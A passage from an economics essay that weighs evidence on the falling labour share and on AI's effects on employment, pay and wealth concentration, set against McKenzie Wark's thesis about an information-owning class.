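Suppose a company spends £60 on wages and £40 on machines, and machines become 20 per cent cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, the company uses about 32 per cent more machinery per worker and spends £42 on machines for every £60 of wages, so the labour share falls from 60 per cent to 59. If the elasticity is 0.5, it spends £36 on machines for every £60 of wages, and the labour share rises to 63 per cent. Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half the worldwide fall in the labour share to cheaper machines and half to higher markups, the margins companies charge over the cost of making one more unit.

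Most studies put the elasticity below one, which would reverse the result. Karabarbounis replies that studies of single companies miss the effect of customers switching from a company that uses many workers to one that uses many machines. This switch leaves the economy with more machinery even if neither company changes its methods. Andrew Glover and Jacob Short re-examined the evidence across countries in 2020 and concluded that the elasticity is no higher than one. Bergholt and colleagues also find that technology that makes capital more productive has supported the labour share in Europe and the United States.

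Even if this explanation is right, it gives Wark's thesis little support. Computers belong to her vector, and the quality-adjusted price of computers and electronics in the United States fell by 52 per cent between 2001 and 2021, while food prices rose by 59 per cent. But her ruling class is supposed to live by controlling something that others can't easily get, and competitors can buy cheap computers too.

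### Software and research as investment

Until 1999, American statisticians treated most company spending on software as a running cost, like electricity. That year they began to count it as investment, and in 2013 they did the same for research and for original films, books and music. They also revised the older figures to match.

Imagine a company with no outside suppliers that sells £100 million of services and pays £60 million in wages, including £10 million to programmers who write software for its own use. Under the old accounting rules, its income is £100 million and its labour share is 60 per cent. Under the new ones, the software also counts as a product, so income is £110 million. Wages haven't changed, so the extra £10 million counts as capital income and the labour share drops to 55 per cent. If the company later moves another £10 million of its wage bill into programming and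 sells as much as before, the share falls to 50 per cent, though everybody still earns the same.

In *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng reversed this change, and the long decline in the American labour share disappeared. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (2026) cites this result as an example of accounting, rather than market power, changing the shares.

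Karabarbounis defends the new rules because software, like a factory, earns money for years. He is surely right about that, but the rules also assign all the extra income to capital. Some of it may go to the people who make the software, for example through their shares in a start-up.

This result fits Wark's thesis better than any other in the debate, because it means the long-run growth in capital's share comes from software, research and creative works, which are roughly what she means by property in information. But statisticians value most of the software and research that companies make for themselves at what it cost to produce. The figures therefore measure how much companies spend on information, not how much rent it brings in or whether its owners dominate anybody else.

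The adjustment also leaves the recent decline in place. When Bergholt and colleagues repeated their analysis with an American series adjusted in this way, the trend rose by about 4 per cent between 1960 and 2000, then fell by 5 per cent by 2021. Over sixty years it barely fell, as Koh and colleagues found, but the drop since 2000 was as large as in the unadjusted series.

The 2025 revision of the international standard for national accounts classifies data as an asset too. When countries adopt it, probably around 2030, the measured labour share is likely to fall again without any worker losing money.

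### Superstar firms

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn and three co-authors studied individual industries using American census records of companies in six sectors between 1982 and 2012. The four largest companies' share of sales rose from 38 to 43 per cent in the average manufacturing industry, and from 15 to 30 per cent in retailing. The labour share fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated.

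The largest companies usually pay out a smaller share of their income in wages, so the overall labour share can fall even if no company reduces its own. Suppose small companies earn £80 million and pay out 70 per cent of it in wages, while one large company earns £20 million and pays out 30 per cent. The overall labour share is 62 per cent. If customers move to the large company until each side earns £50 million, the labour share drops to 50 per cent. Something like this happened in American manufacturing. According to the summary in *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025), the typical company's labour share rose by 3 percentage points while the share for manufacturing as a whole fell by 20.

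Karabarbounis's industry figures are consistent with this. Sixteen of 20 American industries had lower labour shares in 2005–2021 than in 1987–2003, and practically all of the overall decline happened within industries rather than through activity moving between them.

Economists disagree about whether superstar companies are monopolists. The 2025 paper argues that the superstar explanation depends on large companies using market power to charge high markups. Karabarbounis thinks it doesn't, because an automated company can win customers from a labour-intensive one under perfect competition by being cheaper. Concentrated sales alone therefore can't show whether superstars are monopolists.

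Which companies grew matters to Wark's argument. Walmart and Amazon, which she counts as vectoralists for their logistics, helped to concentrate retailing. Wholesale had the largest fall in labour share, 14 points. American statisticians often class companies that design goods and contract out the manufacturing as wholesalers, so some of that fall may have come from companies like the brand owners she describes. But labour's share also fell 12 points in manufacturing, and it fell only 7 points in the information industry, where she would expect the largest fall.

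### Profits above the cost of capital

If owners are collecting rents, pure profit should have grown, and Simcha Barkai tried to measure it in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020). He calculated the cost of capital by multiplying the value of American companies' assets by the return that investors required, then subtracted that cost and the wage bill from income. A company with £200 million of assets has a capital cost of £20 million if investors require a 10 per cent return. If the required return is 5 per cent and income and wages are the same, the capital cost is £10 million and pure profit is £10 million higher.

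Barkai found that between 1984 and 2014, labour's share of non-financial companies' income fell by almost 7 percentage points, and the share covering the cost of capital fell by about as much. The share left as pure profit grew by roughly 13 points. On these figures, workers and investors who earned only an ordinary return both received a smaller share.

Karabarbounis and Neiman call the remainder "factorless income", because nobody knows for certain what it pays for. It could be pure profit, or the return on assets missing from the accounts, such as a brand or a good way of organising work. The estimate of the required return may also be too low, because investors want more compensation for risk than bond yields suggest. In 2019 they showed that a calculation like Barkai's puts pure profit in the 1960s and 1970s above its recent level. That would be surprising if the profit came from control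 of information, since Wark thinks the companies that control it took over in later decades.

Estimates of markups are also disputed. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger calculated in 2020 that the average American markup had risen from about 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. Karabarbounis accepts that markups have risen but says a rise that large makes no economic sense. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* illustrates how much the estimates depend on the way costs are measured, since changing that alone moves the implied markup from 43 per cent to 11 per cent.

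Higher pure profits would be good news for Wark's thesis, but hardly decisive. A local cement monopoly earns them too.

### Houses

Almost all the income from housing counts as capital income, including the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. Rising house prices and rents therefore raise the capital share. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015), Matthew Rognlie measured income after depreciation in the large rich countries and found that housing accounted for the whole increase in capital's share since 1948. In the rest of the economy, capital's share fell until the 1970s and then climbed back to about where it started.

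Jason Furman and Peter Orszag reached a similar conclusion for the United States. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes their finding that productive capital's share had been largely stable while housing capital's had grown.

Housing explains part of the fall in the American labour share since 1946, but it does not explain the recent fall. Karabarbounis puts the decline since 1946 at 6.5 percentage points with housing and 4.5 without it. From 1996 to 2022, the labour share fell by 1.8 points a decade with housing and 2.0 without it.

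This evidence supports Ricardo, as far as it goes. Owners of scarce land near good jobs gained as their cities grew, much as the landlords in his theory gained from growing demand for corn. Wark's scheme includes such landlords, but she treats them as a class that later ruling classes displaced. Many of the owners who gained are also families who work for a living and live in the homes they own.

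### Owners who work

*Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019), by Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, tests whether owners receive capital income without working for it. It uses American tax records that link 11 million businesses to their owners, and looks at companies whose profits go straight onto the owners' personal tax returns. These profits are a main source of income for the richest 1 per cent.

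Most of these owners were of working age, and a typical business was a law firm, medical practice or consultancy with a few dozen employees. When an owner retired or died early, profit fell by about three-quarters. The study therefore classed three-quarters of this profit as a return on the owner's skill, effort and contacts. On that basis, the typical top earner gets most of her income from work.

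Tax law is part of the reason this work looks like profit. After the 1986 reforms, professionals often paid less tax if they took their income as the profit of a small company rather than as a salary. The same four economists estimated in 2022 that this relabelling accounts for about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since the late 1970s.

These results are evidence against the view that owners are passive. They also fit Wark's vectoralist class poorly, since a prosperous dentist owns almost nothing that Wark would call a vector. But an owner can work hard and still gain from her position. A surgeon may earn more because few hospitals compete with hers, and a partner in a law firm keeps part of what the junior lawyers bring in. The study also provides little evidence about shareholders in companies such as Apple and Nvidia, which keep paying dividends when a shareholder dies.

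### Automation, imports and bargaining power

Bergholt and colleagues try to separate the causes of the falling labour share by their other economic effects. In their model, technology that replaces workers raises output but reduces wages and employment. Weaker unions or a larger workforce also lower wages but raise employment. Higher markups raise profits and reduce output. They then use a statistical model to estimate which combination of causes best accounts for the long-run movements. The table gives percentage changes in the trend labour share during each region's main decline.

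| Cause | Europe, 1981–2000 | United States, 2001–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour market (bargaining power and size of the workforce) | −7.3 | +1.2 |
| Technology that replaces workers | −2.8 | −6.5 |
| Technology that makes capital more productive | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| Markups | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| Total | −10.2 | −4.9 |

Offshoring and automation can look alike because both reduce jobs and wages at home. To tell them apart, Bergholt and colleagues compare the share of patents that involve automation with the share of imports in the economy. The American labour share fell by 6.2 per cent between 2001 and 2014, of which they attribute 5.0 to automation and 0.7 to globalisation. Globalisation had lowered the labour share by 2.0 per cent in the 1990s, but other forces offset that fall.

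Wark's history of the carmaker that escapes a strike is about bargaining power, and the European figures support that part of it. In a finer breakdown, weaker bargaining accounts for 4.2 per cent of the European loss between 1981 and 2000, and growth in the workforce for about 3 per cent. But laws and unemployment also weakened European workers, and the method does not isolate the effect of information technology.

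In the United States, which has far more of the companies Wark calls vectoralist, the model's estimates show little loss of bargaining power after 2000 and only a small role for markups. Most of the decline looks like the displacement that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. However, the model can attribute the decline only to the causes it includes. If managers held down pay by threatening to automate, this would probably register as weak bargaining power, and the model has no separate category for income from patents or platforms. Karabarbounis, who favours a common technological cause, would also object that similar declines in Europe and America are unlikely to have unrelated causes.

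### Returns on capital and wages

The capital share can grow without each pound invested earning more. When the return does rise, capital may have become scarcer, its owners may have become more powerful, or companies may have assets that the accounts leave out.

Phillips quotes Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who found that the return on capital in US non-financial companies jumped to a new level around the pandemic and was still high by historical standards in early 2026. The official US labour share implies that an hour's pay has grown about 17 per cent less than the value of an hour's output since 2000. The gap is smaller worldwide. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024) reports that output per hour rose by 58 per cent between 2004 and 2024 and labour income by 53 per cent, so workers' share shrank by about 3 per cent.

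American companies' after-tax profits reached 12.2 per cent of the country's output in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5.8 per cent in 2000, according to Baker (2026) in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*. Part of the increase arises because 2000 was a poor year for profits and Congress has since cut the tax on them. Even so, the increase is worth $2.1 trillion a year.

Baker's industry figures are the closest the accounts come to a test of who gained. Between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, the economy grew by 53.5 per cent in money terms. Profits rose by 303 per cent in computers and electronics, 292 per cent in chemicals (mostly drugs) and 270 per cent in information, compared with 47.5 per cent in food processing. These figures fit Wark's thesis well, but profits rose most in fossil fuels, by 590 per cent. Oil companies had a weak year in 2019, and their gains since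 then owe more to the price of oil than to their knowledge of where to find it.

Returns jumped before businesses were buying much AI, so AI can't have started the rise, but it is adding to it now. Baker calculates that profits are $460 billion a year higher than they would be if their share of output had stayed at its late-2024 level. Nvidia's annual operating profit grew by about $215 billion over roughly the same period. Even after tax, that increase is more than a third of the $460 billion.

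Some of this gain in profits may be temporary. When Google buys a chip, Nvidia books its profit at once, while Google spreads the cost over the chip's useful life. Companies' total profits therefore look highest while spending on chips is growing fastest, and depreciation reduces them later. The labour share wouldn't recover as a result, because the official measure counts depreciation as part of capital's income.

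## What studies of robots and AI at work have found

National accounts show how income was divided, but not whether machines replaced workers. To find that out, economists compare places, companies or occupations that adopted a new machine early with others that adopted it late or never. Some studies measure whether jobs disappear, some whether pay falls, and a few whether the labour share falls. A finding on one of these outcomes does not reliably predict the others.

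Suppose a factory employs 100 people at £30,000 each and adds £5 million a year to the value of its materials. It buys robots, wins new customers, raises that figure to £6 million and hires ten more people at the same pay. Its labour share drops from 60 per cent to 55, even though it employs more people. If a competitor without robots loses orders and lays off fifteen people, the industry has five fewer jobs, although the company with the robots has more.

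### Companies that bought robots

*Competing with Robots* (2020), by Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge, followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. The 598 that bought robots were large companies with about a fifth of all manufacturing jobs. Compared with other companies, their value added grew by 20 per cent more, their staff's working hours by 11 per cent more and hourly pay by about 1 per cent more. Their labour share fell by 4.3 percentage points. When the share of a company's competition that used robots rose by ten percentage points, its own staff's hours fell by about 2.5 per cent. Taking adopters and competitors together, industries with more robots ended up with fewer jobs.

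Spanish companies showed a similar pattern between 1990 and 2016. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found that companies that adopted robots increased their output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and their employment by about 10 per cent, while labour's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

But a growing company is more likely to buy robots, and it would take customers from its competitors even without them. In *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (2022), Johannes Hirvonen, Aapo Stenhammar and Joonas Tuhkuri made a fairer comparison, between Finnish manufacturers that won a government subsidy for new machinery and others that did not. The subsidized companies hired more workers and kept the same mix of skills, apparently because they used the machines to make new products.

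Company-wide averages can hide losses among some staff. In *Robots and Workers* (2023), Acemoglu, Hans Koster and Ceren Ozgen followed Dutch employees from 2009 to 2020. Companies that adopted robots grew, as in France. People in routine manual jobs earned less and were less likely to be in work, while other workers gained.

### Robots and regional employment

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) covers 722 American commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work, between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the proportion of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent, relative to other areas. After allowing for the small gains other areas get from cheaper goods, they estimate that the national falls were 0.2 points and 0.42 per cent. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period, so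 the loss was modest compared with the recession that followed, which lowered the proportion of people in work by more than four points.

A car town in decline might lose jobs for reasons unrelated to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each area's robot use from its earlier mix of industries and from how fast the same industries in five European countries had adopted robots. They also controlled for Chinese imports and offshoring. However, carmakers used more robots than any other industry, so the estimate of robots' effect on jobs still depends heavily on regions that relied on carmaking.

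Studies of other countries found milder effects. *Robots at Work* (2018), by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, covers 17 rich countries from 1993 to 2007 and finds that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment. In Germany, according to *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021), robots reduced manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs made up for the losses. Factory workers mostly stayed with their employers and moved to other tasks. The losses fell mostly on young people, because factories created fewer openings for them.

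Robots also seem to have affected bargaining. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that American companies between 1980 and 2016 tended to automate jobs that paid workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Employers gain most by replacing workers who earn such a premium, which a strong union may have won for them. This fits Wark's history of the carmaker, although in that case the work went to another plant rather than to a machine.

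### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

In the closely watched study *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use American payroll records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for employers. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time staff each month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, a rating of how far a language model could do or assist with their tasks. The most exposed group includes accountants, software developers and customer-service staff, and the least exposed includes cleaners, plumbers and dishwashers.

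Across all ages, employment changed little after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, growing by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and about 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by 10 per cent in the other three. The study's headline figure is the resulting gap of 19 per cent, since a workforce of 100 that shrinks to 89 is 19 per cent smaller than one that grows to 110. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

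The 19 per cent measures a gap between two employment numbers, not a count of lost jobs. If a graduate who would have become a bookkeeper works in a warehouse instead, the first number falls and the second rises, so one person widens the gap twice. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 2 per cent, though that is still a poor result because employment grew in every older age group.

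The shortfall arose because companies hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, much as German factories did when they installed robots. Young people already in those jobs left their employers no more often than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do to distinguish two ways of using AI. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks, such as accounting. In occupations where people mostly use the model to learn, check or improve their own work, young workers' employment held up, and that of workers over 40 grew a little faster.

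These results seem to conflict with an earlier trial. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, with the least experienced agents gaining most. Employers may still hire fewer beginners, even if AI makes them much better, because a company has only so many customers with problems. If each agent can solve more of them, the company needs fewer agents, and the easiest way to cut the number is to leave vacancies unfilled.

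### Interest rates, remote work and the pandemic

The gap may have causes other than AI. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies were starting to think they had hired too many people during the pandemic. Remote work may discourage companies from hiring beginners, who learn by sitting next to colleagues, and companies can often move remote jobs abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test these explanations by comparing occupations that are similar in each respect and measuring how much of the gap remains. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026.

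| Allowing for | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Proportion of college graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 (could be chance) |

Interest rates explain little of the gap in this test, and the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall. The test is imperfect because it measures sensitivity to rates from events before 2020, which mainly affected industries such as construction. The results also hardly change when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations or technology firms, so over-hiring in Silicon Valley can't fully explain the gap. Offshoring can't fully explain it either, since the gap also appears in jobs that people have to do on site, such as bank teller and receptionist.

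Adjusting for education halves the gap, but the data don't show whether the adjusted figure is more accurate. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, it would hurt graduates, and the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. If graduates lost ground for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

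Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 because office staff could work from home. Their lead over the least exposed jobs grew by about 13 points, then shrank, and by November 2022 it was back to its 2018–2019 level. If the decline were only the end of the pandemic boom, it should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the earlier part of the fall, which AI chatbots can't have caused.

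Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler dispute the finding on remote work. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), they use online professional profiles and job advertisements and find that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data and still found that AI exposure predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires, so the disagreement probably comes from the different data.

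The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap between the most and least exposed jobs. It contains mostly larger employers that survived the whole period, and young people may have found work at new companies outside it. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's large household survey, which could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services the two sources agree closely, at 23 and 21 points. In education, health and public administration they show gaps in opposite directions. The evidence for an AI effect is therefore strongest in office work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

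### Graduates and missing office jobs

Two studies of new American graduates, both from September 2026, seem to contradict each other. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that among the graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying sectors. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in graduate unemployment from June to August 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but have stopped looking raises the rate by nearly two points but does not change this result.

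The two results can both be right. A marketing graduate working in a café counts as employed for Fairlie and Wu, while her low pay shows up in the Census figures. Fairlie and Wu also look at all recent graduates together. If a fifth of them had the most exposed degrees and AI put 5% of that fifth out of work, the overall unemployment rate would rise by one percentage point, which a household survey could easily miss. Fairlie and Wu, like Lambert and Schindler, find some link with remote work.

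In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, summarise its main finding, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had continued its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off.

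The 1.5 million estimate assumes that the earlier growth trend would have continued. There are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs by the report's definition, and the earlier trend would have led to about 33.4 million. A slowdown of two-thirds of a percentage point a year since 2019 for any other reason, such as an ageing workforce, would account for the whole gap. The fall of 700,000 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on that assumption. The report cautions that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

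Their evidence on beginners comes closer to testing the effect of AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while across the wider economy it hardly changed. If entry-level jobs normally make up 30 per cent of advertisements, their share would have fallen to between 27.6 and 29.1 per cent. This is a small change, and advertisements are an uncertain guide to hiring.

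RAISE US was set up to help workers through an AI upheaval, so it has some reason to find one. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that it started with more than $500 million for education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. However, the payroll data suggest much the same about hiring.

### Pay

Pay has moved much less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base salaries between exposed and other occupations, either for people who stayed in their jobs or for new recruits. Their figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Employers also rarely cut existing employees' salaries, so a weaker job market may affect hiring years before it affects pay.

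The best evidence that AI has not changed pay comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. The workers came from eleven occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists, accountants and teachers. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers in the same occupation whose employers did and did not encourage chatbot use. They found no effect on earnings or hours in any of the eleven occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

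This design controls for interest rates and the pandemic better than comparing occupations does, because a Danish accountant whose employer promotes chatbots faces the same economy as one whose employer doesn't. It is weaker on hiring, since people who never got a job have no employer to compare. The data also end in 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and seldom carried out a day's work on their own.

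Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment company Apollo Global Management, reach the opposite conclusion for the United States in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Claude conversations to measure how much each one uses AI. After 2023, real wage growth in the occupations that use AI most fell by 6.7 per cent relative to the rest, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The total is about a quarter of one per cent of what all American employees received in 2019.

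Their design counts any other change in those occupations after 2023 as an effect of AI. Service workers have the largest losses, at 24.3 per cent, and top earners show no significant effect. Low-paid service workers got unusually large pay rises in 2021 and 2022, when employers were short of staff, and slower pay growth afterwards would look like an effect of AI in this comparison. It would be surprising if AI had cut pay for the people who use it least at work but not for the professionals who use it most.

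### AI and the labour share

Evidence on AI and the labour share is thinner, and most of it predates language models. *AI Innovation and the Labor Share in European Regions* (2025), by Antonio Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini, compared regions by the number of AI patents their inventors produced. Each doubling of a region's AI patenting went with a fall of 0.5 to 1.6 per cent in its labour share, which would take an average region from 52 per cent to between 51.7 and 51.2. Highly and moderately skilled workers lost most, mainly through lower pay. But regions that invent AI don't necessarily use it, and their labour share might fall because successful technology companies book their profits there.

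American companies that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster than others, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024). A typical difference in AI investment, measured by the number of AI specialists employed, was associated with about 20 per cent more sales and 18 per cent more employees over eight years. Because sales and jobs rose by similar amounts, there is little sign that AI replaced workers inside these companies. But the companies that gained were mostly large already, so AI could lower the national labour share by helping superstar firms grow, even if those firms replace none of their own workers.

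The evidence on how generative AI affects the labour share is indirect. In Humlum and Vestergaard's study, Danish workers saved about 3 per cent of their working time, and only 3 to 7 per cent of the value of that saving reached their pay. If employers turned the saved time into extra output, labour's share of that output would be tiny. But workers may have spent much of the time on longer breaks, which would leave the labour share unchanged.

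*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 per cent reported that AI had so far had no effect on employment or productivity at their company. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. If pay per worker stayed the same, those changes would reduce a labour share of 60 per cent to about 59.1 per cent.

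### Programmers, writers and designers

Programmers are the largest group of Wark's hackers for whom there are good data. An earlier version of the payroll study found that by July 2025 employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 per cent below its peak in late 2022. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do* that the Burning Glass Institute and the charity Girls Who Code found that job advertisements for beginner developers fell by 27 per cent in four years, while senior developers' pay jumped.

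In the payroll data, the pay of young developers who had jobs grew somewhat faster than that of older developers after ChatGPT's release, although the difference later narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may have stopped hiring the cheaper beginners, which would raise average pay among young developers without anyone getting a rise. A tax rule may also have contributed to the decline among young developers, since from 2022 American companies could no longer deduct the whole cost of software development in the year they paid for it, but it can't explain the similar decline in customer service.

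The effects of AI can appear sooner in freelance work, because clients can just stop placing orders. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied more than a million advertisements on a large online platform in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025). Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for jobs that AI could easily do, such as writing and coding, had dropped by 21 per cent relative to those for jobs that depend on manual skills. After image generators appeared, advertisements for image-making fell by 17 per cent. Because the study compares different kinds of work on the same platform, a general slowdown can't explain the results, though a sudden change in demand for writing in particular could. Some clients may also have given the work to their own staff, who could now do it with a chatbot, and the platform's data wouldn't include that work.

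The Danish journalists and developers on regular salaries had lost nothing by 2024. On this evidence, AI has harmed people who sell finished text, code or artwork, and people seeking a first job making them, much more than experienced staff. That matches part of Wark's description, in which vectoralists pay a small elite of hackers well and make the rest of the work routine. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that experience is scarce and a model makes each experienced developer more productive. Under either explanation, companies that hire few beginners now will have fewer experienced developers to choose from in ten years. Unless models can do senior work by then, those developers will have strong bargaining power.

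## How capital income turns into concentrated wealth

Experienced developers often receive part of their pay in shares, so some of the income that AI moves from wages to profits goes back to workers. A rise in capital's share of income increases inequality only if some people own far more capital than others or earn a better return on it.

Shifting national income from wages to capital directly raises the share going to the people with the highest incomes only slightly. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, calculate that in 1980 the 1 per cent of Americans with the highest incomes received 15.3 per cent of all capital income and 8.3 per cent of all labour income. Moving one percentage point of national income from wages to capital would therefore have raised their share of total income by only 0.07 points. Yet that share doubled from 10 per cent to 20 per cent by 2012. Higher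 pay at the top explains part of the increase, and the rest depends on how the ownership of capital became more concentrated.

### Who owns the shares

In early 2026 the richest 1 per cent of American households owned $27.6 trillion of shares, half of all the shares that households held, according to Federal Reserve data cited by the investment website The Motley Fool. The richest 0.1 per cent owned nearly half of that $27.6 trillion. Their holdings grew from $11.3 trillion to $13.3 trillion in a year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). The averages in the table assume about 134 million households.

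| Households by wealth | Shares held, $ trillion | Part of the total | Average per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | 13.3 | 24% | about $100 million |
| Next 0.9% | 14.3 | 26% | about $12 million |
| Next 9% | 20.4 | 37% | about $1.7 million |
| Next 40% | 6.6 | 12% | about $120,000 |
| Poorest half | 0.6 | 1% | about $9,000 |

With ownership like this, the direct effect is larger than it was in 1980. If the richest 1 per cent earn about a tenth of all wages, moving one percentage point of national income from wages to dividends on these stocks raises their share of national income by about 0.4 percentage points.

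The table leaves out shares held in workplace pension plans, which are spread more widely. According to the Federal Reserve, the 0.9 per cent of households just below the top 0.1 per cent own 26 per cent of the shares in the table but only 10.6 per cent of the money in defined-contribution pension plans. Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center estimated in 2020 that foreign investors held about 40 per cent of American corporate equity, including the subsidiaries of foreign companies. Retirement plans held about 30 per cent, and Americans' ordinary taxable accounts held only about a quarter. A large part of any extra profit from AI will therefore go to pension savers and to people outside the United States.

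Shares made up a record 33 per cent of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 per cent at the peak of the dot-com boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Rising share prices were the main reason the richest 1 per cent held 31.7 per cent of all American wealth in the third quarter of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) calls that the highest level since the Second World War.

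### When the return exceeds growth

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate when the return on capital, r, exceeds the growth rate of the economy, g. If r is 5 per cent and g is 1 per cent, an heir who reinvests a fifth of the income from a fortune keeps it growing as fast as the economy. If the heir reinvests more, the fortune grows faster than the economy.

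Wealth can concentrate when the return on capital exceeds economic growth (r > g), but whether it does depends on how much owners save. Suppose a group of owners holds 30 per cent of a country's wealth, earns 8 per cent a year on it and saves four-fifths of that income. Their wealth grows by 6.4 per cent a year, while everyone else's grows by 2 per cent, in line with the economy.

| Year | Owners' wealth | Everyone else's wealth | Owners' share |
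|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 10 | 56 | 85 | 40% |
| 20 | 104 | 104 | 50% |
| 30 | 193 | 127 | 60% |

The owners' share doubles in thirty years although they work no harder and nobody else gets poorer. If they spent three-quarters of their income instead of a fifth, their wealth would also grow by 2 per cent and their share would stay at 30 per cent.

The example assumes that the owners can keep earning 8 per cent on a rapidly growing stock of capital. If the country's wealth starts at five years of national income, the owners' returns rise from 12 per cent of national income in the first year to 43 per cent after thirty years, which requires a large rise in capital's share of income. If extra capital pushes the return down faster than the stock grows, the owners' income share falls and the process stalls.

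Piketty also found that large fortunes earn more than small ones. Between 1980 and 2010 the endowments of Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2 per cent a year after inflation, while American university endowments of less than $100 million earned 6.2 per cent. Large funds can hire better managers and buy investments that are not open to small savers.

Piketty's theory fits the recent past less well. Pomona College's *Piketty on Inheritance* (2022), a set of course notes, points out that inequality since the 1980s grew largely because some people received extraordinary salaries. That makes r > g more a forecast than an explanation of the rise. The American tax records described earlier, in which most top earners work in their own businesses, support this objection.

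### How automation raises the return

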